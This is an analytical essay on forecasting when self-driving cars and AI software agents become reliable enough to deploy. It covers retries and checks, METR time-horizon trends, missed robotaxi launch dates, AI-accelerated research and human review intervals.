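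Driving systems can also be supervised or unsupervised, but supervising one is much harder because a driver has to notice a mistake within seconds, whereas a programmer can read a proposed change later and reject it. A supervised software agent can therefore be worth paying for at one nine or even less, while a driver who had to correct one manoeuvre in ten would probably prefer to drive without the system.

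Software agents can also retry a failed task, whereas a car cannot undo a crash. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90 percent of attempts at any task, its failures are independent, and a check catches every failure. If it can try up to three times, it fails on only one task in 1,000. Retrying adds two nines for about 11 percent more attempts on average, without any improvement to the agent. If the agent instead fails every time on the same tenth of tasks, retrying adds nothing.

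Real agents fall between these cases. With a perfect check and 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B would complete 89 percent of Thinkingbox tasks, up from 52 percent. That is a gain of about two thirds of a nine, which leaves the model just short of its first nine.

The check also limits how much retrying can help. If it misses one failure in ten, about 1.1 percent of the results it accepts are wrong, so the agent stays at about two nines however often it tries. To gain the next nine by retrying, engineers need a check that misses a tenth as many failures. In refactoring, the obvious check is to run the automated tests. The best model on the shared software met SWE Atlas's full requirements 39 percent of the time, so only about half to two thirds of its work that passed the tests also met those requirements. Many of the shortcomings would not break the program but would make it harder to maintain.

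Office work is harder to check automatically. Li and colleagues found that in many failed attempts, the agent made changes to the records that were valid in themselves, and the attempt ended normally. An agent that refunds the wrong order produces no error message, and the refund may be impossible to reverse if the customer has already spent the money. The agent's confidence is little help as a check because it separates successes from failures poorly.

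Software has an advantage in exposure. Li and colleagues could reset the simulated company's records after each attempt and start again, whereas a car company has to keep driving or build a simulator that reproduces real roads. They also used the benchmark's checks as rewards to train agents, so failures in testing can be used directly to improve the next version. If the k/t law holds for agents, each additional nine takes ten times as much testing, which is far easier to do in software. But their simulated customers are cooperative and never change their minds, so this testing cannot uncover failures that confused or dishonest customers would cause. A developer can also ship an update to every user quickly, but updates can bring regressions, as GPT-4's users found in 2023.

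Karpathy's doubts come partly from his own programming. In the October 2025 interview, he said that coding agents had helped little with nanochat, his small working copy of ChatGPT in about 8,000 lines of code. He had written his own version of a standard component, and the models kept trying to put the standard one back. Retrying does not fix that kind of mistake. He called such code "slop", though he found the models useful for routine parts and for completing lines as he typed. His experience is weak evidence about current agents, because Opus 4.7, one of the two leading models on SWE Atlas, came out six months later.

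After the interview, Karpathy wrote that his forecasts were five to ten times more pessimistic than those he heard at AI parties in San Francisco, but still optimistic compared with the forecasts of people who dismiss AI. He expects it to take about a decade to build agents that could do an employee's work.

Newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz disputes that estimate in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He accepts that self-driving can always "pick up more nines" but thinks Waymo already works so well that the missing nines don't make the technology unfinished. He sees driving as an example of slow adoption and notes that Waymo's weekly rides rose from 100,000 in August 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025.

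Mowshowitz objects most strongly to Karpathy's assumption that AI will keep improving at about the pace of the past decade. He argues that investment has grown enormously and that AI already speeds up AI research. This is compatible with each nine taking the same amount of work, since a team working twice as fast would finish each in half the time. He also thinks that developers can make up for one weakness in a system by putting more resources into the rest. If he is right, the years each nine took in self-driving are a poor guide to how long it will take in software. But he does not answer Karpathy's point about damaging errors in production code, and faster research would not by itself help a company notice a wrong refund.

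## Forecasting when a system will be reliable enough to deploy

Forecasting a launch date requires three estimates: how often the system fails now, how rarely it must fail before people can rely on it, and how long each additional nine takes. Karpathy and Mowshowitz disagree about the third. Self-driving companies have missed launch dates by misjudging all three.

### Launch dates that companies missed

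In December 2015 Elon Musk said Tesla would reach complete autonomy in about two years. In October 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he expected more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla gave its first driverless rides in January 2026, ten years after the first of these forecasts.

Musk's largest error was probably in estimating how long each nine would take. At the pace Karpathy recalled, two years is enough for about one nine, so the 2015 forecast could have come true only if Tesla had already been within one nine of its goal. Tesla published no failure rate at the time, so outsiders can't tell how far he also misjudged the starting point. But in 2019 he was still forecasting one or two years. If he had measured the gap and found it wider than expected, he would have moved the date much further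 away after the first miss, so his forecasts probably didn't come from a measured failure rate.

Waymo planned to open a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2018. The service opened that December, but with safety drivers behind the wheel, and the public could not ride without one until October 2020. California's disengagement reports show a pace of one nine every four years from 2017 to 2020. At that pace, a delay of nearly two years corresponds to about half a nine, or a factor of three in the failure rate. An error of that size in Waymo's estimate of its failure rate, or of the rate it needed, would explain the delay. The error was more likely in the needed rate, because nobody knew how many miles between disengagements would make it safe to remove the driver.

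Waymo's forecast of its scale was much further off. In March 2018 it said that up to 20,000 Jaguar cars, built over two years, could serve a million trips a day. Understanding Robots puts Waymo's fleet at around 4,000 vehicles in 2026, and in its busiest month in California the company completed about 51,000 driverless rides a day. Reliability is only part of the reason for the shortfall, since a fleet also needs permits, depots and customers.

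General Motors said in late 2017 that Cruise would launch a driverless service in big cities in 2019. In July 2019, Cruise postponed the launch to do more testing. It opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in early 2022, a little over two years late. At Cruise's 2019 to 2020 pace of one nine every three years, that delay corresponds to about 0.7 of a nine, or a fivefold error in one of the two rates.

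Cruise also misjudged the rate it needed. The mistake became clear only after the launch, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, which ended its driverless operation. Cruise had improved its miles per disengagement, but that measure does not cover what a car does after a collision.

### A procedure for setting a date

A forecast that avoids these errors takes five steps.

1. Fix the unit and the threshold, such as one failure in 10,000 tasks.
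2. Measure today's failure rate in that unit, and note how many failures the measurement rests on.
3. Estimate the years per nine. Take the time that exposure or compute needs to grow tenfold and divide it by the growth slope or scaling exponent.
4. Add the time for proof, during which nobody may change the system.
5. State a range that covers the plausible values from steps 2 and 3.

Suppose a software agent succeeds on 99 percent of its tasks and needs to reach 99.99 percent, a gap of two nines. Suppose also that the number of tasks it handles grows tenfold every year. With a growth slope of 1, which is the k/t law, the agent gains one nine a year. With a slope of 0.5 it gains one every two years, and with a slope of 0.25, one every four years.

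Showing with 95 percent confidence that an agent is at least 99.99 percent reliable takes 30,000 tasks in a row without a failure, or 300 days at 100 test tasks a day. An agent that only just meets that threshold would fail about three times in 30,000 tasks, so it would pass the test only one time in 20. An agent one nine better would pass about three times in four. A careful forecaster therefore adds a margin of up to one more nine to the threshold.

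| Years per nine | Years to gain two nines | With 300 days of proof | With one nine of margin as well | Growth in use needed for two nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 100 times |
| 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 10,000 times |
| 4 | 8 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 100 million times |

The last column is a check on whether the forecast is possible. If the agent handles 1,000 tasks a day now, the slowest case requires it to handle 100 billion a day in eight years. Its use will stop growing long before then, so more use alone won't produce the two nines in that case.

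Uncertainty about the current success rate widens the range further. If the 99 percent comes from three failures in 300 tasks, the true figure could be between 1.5 and 2.7 nines. Reaching four nines would then require another 1.3 to 2.5 nines. At two years per nine, that would take 2.6 to 4.9 years, not counting the time needed to prove the system's reliability.

Some systems can be tested quickly. A team that runs 1,000 test tasks a day finishes in one month what would take ten months at 100 a day. A self-driving car company can't speed up testing in the same way, because even tens of millions of miles on a private track would reveal little about how its cars perform on public roads, which are far more chaotic. Understanding Robots describes a chicken-and-egg problem, in which regulators would like evidence of safety before a large launch but only a large launch produces it. Good results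 on a few chosen routes, or with a safety driver on board, don't guarantee the same results across a city without one.

### Converting time horizons into nines

The best-known trend in software agents' abilities is measured in task length rather than in nines. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR gives agents software tasks, records how long skilled people need for each, and fits a curve of success against human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve puts the agent's chance of success at 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which that chance is 80 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks both for new models on more than a hundred tasks.

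Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the length of task the best models can complete has been doubling about every four months. A longer time horizon means an agent can attempt longer tasks at the same reliability. To convert this trend into nines of reliability, a forecaster has to calculate how the failure rate on a fixed task falls as the horizon grows.

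The simplest model for this forecast is the one that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In this model, a task consists of many steps, any of which could end the attempt, and longer tasks have more steps. If failures come at a constant rate per minute of human working time, success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50 percent horizon. The horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance.

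For tasks of length t much shorter than the horizon h, the failure rate is about 0.69 × t/h, so doubling the horizon halves the failure rate. Cutting the failure rate tenfold takes log₂10, or about 3.3, doublings. If each doubling takes four months, each additional nine takes about 13 months.

Ord's model also implies that the 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent horizon. METR's 2025 paper found that the 80 percent horizon was four to six times shorter. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent, a ratio of nearly 11. Success therefore declines more gradually with task length than a half-life model predicts.

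METR's own curve has an extra parameter, β, that sets how gradual the decline is. On this curve the odds of failure, meaning failures per success, are (t/h)^β. At the 80 percent horizon there is one failure for every four successes, so (t₈₀/h)^β = 1/4, which gives

β = log 4 / log(h/t₈₀).

Cutting the odds of failure tenfold on a fixed task requires the horizon to grow by a factor of 10^(1/β), or 3.32/β doublings. Once failures are rare, the odds of failure nearly equal the error rate, so each additional nine takes about that many doublings. For Opus 4.5, β is log 4 / log 10.7, or 0.58, so each nine takes about 5.7 doublings.

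| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | β | Doublings per nine | Months per nine, at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's half-life model | h | 0.32 h | not used | 3.3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.58 | 5.7 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.53 | 6.3 | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | about 4 h | at most 1 | at least 3.3 | at least 13 |

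The Opus 4.6 row uses METR's February 2026 estimates, which are based on a newer set of tasks than those in the Opus 4.5 row. For Mythos Preview, the newest model here, METR could say only that the 50 percent horizon is at least 16 hours, because its tasks were too short to measure more. The 80 percent figure comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the writer and investor Ramez Naam. Since the true 50 percent horizon could be much longer, this pair sets only a minimum.

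The choice of curve matters more as the target rises. One example is a task that needs an hour of skilled work, with the forecast starting from Opus 4.5's horizon.

| | Half-life model | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the one-hour task at the start | 87% | 71% |
| 50% horizon needed for 99% success | 69 hours | 2,600 hours |
| Doublings needed | 3.8 | 9.1 |
| Months needed | 15 | 36 |

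The same measured horizon and doubling time lead to dates 21 months apart. METR's curve implies that an agent that completes hour-long tasks 99% of the time would also have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person more than a year.

### How far to trust the conversion

Both calculations extrapolate far beyond the measurements. An 80 percent success rate is only 0.7 of a nine, and METR wrote in 2025 that it could not confidently measure horizons at 95 percent. The fitted curve has no minimum failure rate, so it implies that the failure rate on any task eventually approaches zero. But if an agent fails 2 percent of tasks for reasons unrelated to their length, such as misreading the request, it will not reach 99 percent on even the shortest tasks until engineers fix those causes separately.

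Ord has since given up his model. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord now thinks "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" and that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao argues that METR's curve can't show a falling rate either. If an agent fails faster in hard tasks than in easy ones, few of the hard tasks survive to the later minutes, so the overall failure rate appears to fall even if the rate within each task is constant.

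Repeated runs of the same task can help tell these explanations apart. In METR's data, all runs of a task ended the same way 83 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent if the runs were independent. This fits the idea that agents either master a task or keep failing it. Zhao's analysis of five leading models in an older release of the data suggested that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view. That result relies on several assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and in the newer release it depends on how METR obtained the human times.

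This dispute matters less than it seems for the conversion into nines. The formula uses the average over tasks of a given length, which METR's curve describes regardless of what happens inside each task. The dispute matters more for anyone who wants the same task to succeed every time. Merlet Echavarría, whose work Zhao cites, found that the task length at which agents succeed in all four of four runs half the time is about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50 percent horizon. At four months per doubling, closing that gap would take about five months.

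Doublings of the time horizon are not all equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Moving the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A doubling time measured while models were in the 2-to-30-minute range would be too short for forecasting progress beyond it.

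The doubling time has held up better against errors in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, varied how the analysis treats those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that would shift a forecast date by only about 1.2 doublings, or five months. An error in β matters more, because it multiplies the time needed for each additional nine.

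### What agents achieve on real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to mark the result, which real work often lacks. Naam argues that the benchmark therefore exaggerates what agents can do in use. From company data, he estimates that agents reach 80 percent success on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's own figure to adjust for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates derived from benchmarks are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Real-world horizons would need about five doublings to reach those estimates, which would take 20 months if they also double every four months. Naam thinks they grow much more slowly.

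OpenAI's figures can be converted into nines as a check. Its *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates that the share of research tasks agents complete on their own rose between March and October from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

| Task length | Failure rate, March to October | Months per nine at that pace | Failures per success, March to October | Months per tenfold cut in these odds |
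|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 77% to 54% | 45 | 3.3 to 1.2 | 15 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 87% to 65% | 55 | 6.7 to 1.9 | 13 |

The two measures differ threefold or more because a failure rate can't exceed 100 percent, so even large improvements barely lower it while most attempts fail. On a curve like METR's, the odds of failure fall at a steady rate, and the failure rate falls about as fast once failures are rare. If the odds of failure on two-to-four-hour tasks kept falling at this pace, agents would complete 90 percent of them by early 2028 and 99 percent by the middle of 2029. Seven months of data from a single company are weak evidence for a forecast of nearly three years, and researchers may have changed the tasks they delegate during those months.

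These odds have fallen about as fast as the benchmark conversion implies, which seems to contradict the slow growth Naam finds. One possible explanation is that he looks at 80 percent success, where tasks are short and the remaining failures may have little to do with length. Agents could then keep improving quickly at long tasks they mostly fail while gaining few nines at short tasks they mostly complete. Other tests on real work also show a gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work and none met the standard it sets for an employee.

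### Why the next nine could come sooner

The main argument for faster progress is that AI systems now help build their successors. METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic and found that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It saw no evidence of major bottlenecks ahead.

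If the growth of time horizons sped up by the same factor, the 13 and 23 months per nine would fall to about 7 and 12. These estimates are probably too optimistic, because the four-month doubling time already includes some of the acceleration, and an index of general ability doesn't measure rare errors.

The finding is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations are still very unsure how to interpret much of it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the speed-up.

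In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, less than a year away, though he adds that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. He also notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Forecasts about software have thus been too cautious, whereas the robotaxi companies' dates were too early.

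Growing use could also help, since it exposes faults. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, up 62 percent from September. If exposure kept growing at that rate, it would rise tenfold in about five months, and reliability would too under the k/t law. But one month's growth in one company's spending isn't enough to support such a forecast, and extra use improves reliability only if somebody notices the failures and corrects them.

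### Why it could take longer

Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as code and mathematics. When success is hard to define or takes months to confirm, developers have far fewer reliable examples of failure to train on. METR's latest results, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include such tasks. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers who studied agents' reliability, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

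After each additional nine, the remaining failures are ten times rarer, and a faster research team still has to find them. Automated researchers can repair a fault as soon as someone reports it, but they can make faults appear sooner only through simulation or generated tests, which have limits.

Measurement becomes a bottleneck as tasks get longer. Measuring a 99 percent success rate takes roughly 3,000 tasks. If each one takes a skilled person 40 hours, and a person has to complete each task once to establish its length, the human work comes to 120,000 hours, or about 60 years for one full-time employee. Developers could avoid much of that work by running the agent many times on fewer tasks, but they would learn little about the kinds of task they left out. An agent could therefore reach a 99 percent success rate on week-long tasks some time before anyone could show it.

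These delays apply most to forecasts like Karpathy's, that it will take a decade until agents can do an employee's whole job. Faster research matters most to forecasts of ability, such as how long a task an agent can sometimes complete. Someone who considers both might expect agents to sometimes complete month-long projects years before companies can trust them to do a week's work unsupervised.

### Deploying before the nines arrive

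Companies rarely wait for the full number of nines. They put a person where the system is weak or restrict what it does, and either choice lowers the threshold in the first step of the procedure. If a reviewer catches nine failures in ten, a service that needs 99.99 percent can use an agent with 99.9 percent. At two years per nine, that brings the launch forward by two years. This assumes the reviewer stays alert, which is harder when only one result in 1,000 is wrong.

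Liang calculates the number of steps between checks as log R / log p, rounded down, where p is the reliability per step and R is the lowest acceptable chance that every step between checks succeeds. The table applies this formula to a task of 1,000 steps, with R again at 80 percent.

| Reliability per step | Steps between checks | Checks per task | Checks saved by the last nine |
|---|---|---|---|
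| 90% | 2 | 500 | |
| 99% | 22 | 45 | 455 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 4 | 41 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 0 | 4 |

Each nine saves only about a tenth as many checks as the one before. If a check takes five minutes, moving from 90 to 99 percent saves a person 38 hours on this task, the next nine saves about three and a half hours, and the one after that saves 20 minutes. The later nines are hardly worth the effort for a single task, but they are worthwhile for a company that runs thousands of such tasks or wants to run tasks of 100,000 steps.

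The interval also depends heavily on how much risk the person accepts. An agent with three nines of reliability per step needs a check every 223 steps if the person accepts an 80 percent chance of no errors between checks, but every 10 steps if they require 99 percent. The stricter requirement shortens the interval as much as losing about 1.3 nines of per-step reliability would.

Checking an agent less often doesn't necessarily reduce how much a person has to read. In Liang's model, the effort of verification grows with the amount of output, so a person who checks after 223 steps has 223 steps of work to inspect. More nines reduce interruptions and corrections, but they reduce the reading only if a program can do the checking or the person comes to trust the agent enough to sample its work. Liang notes that learning how far to trust an agent takes experience in proportion to the work.

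Remote assistance applies the same idea to cars. If each of 4,000 robotaxis asks for help once an hour and each request takes two minutes, the company needs about 133 people on duty at any moment. If requests are ten times rarer, it needs about 13. A company can therefore launch with a car that often needs help, provided that the car detects when it needs help and the assistant answers correctly. Waymo's school-bus failure in January 2026 happened even though the car asked for help.

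Restricting which tasks a system does can raise its reliability more than a year of progress would. OpenAI's agents succeed on 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but on only 25 percent of those that involve writing code for running models and serving them to users, an 11-fold difference in the odds of failure. At the pace of 2026, the agents would need 13 to 16 months to improve that much, but a company that gives them only the monitoring tasks gets the higher success rate immediately.

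Launching in a narrow domain also limits the forecast to that domain. Zoox can add nines of reliability, and demonstrate them, on its few public routes in San Francisco without learning much about how its cars would perform in the rest of the city. A company that expands its service needs a new forecast for the added streets or tasks, starting from the failure rate it measures there.
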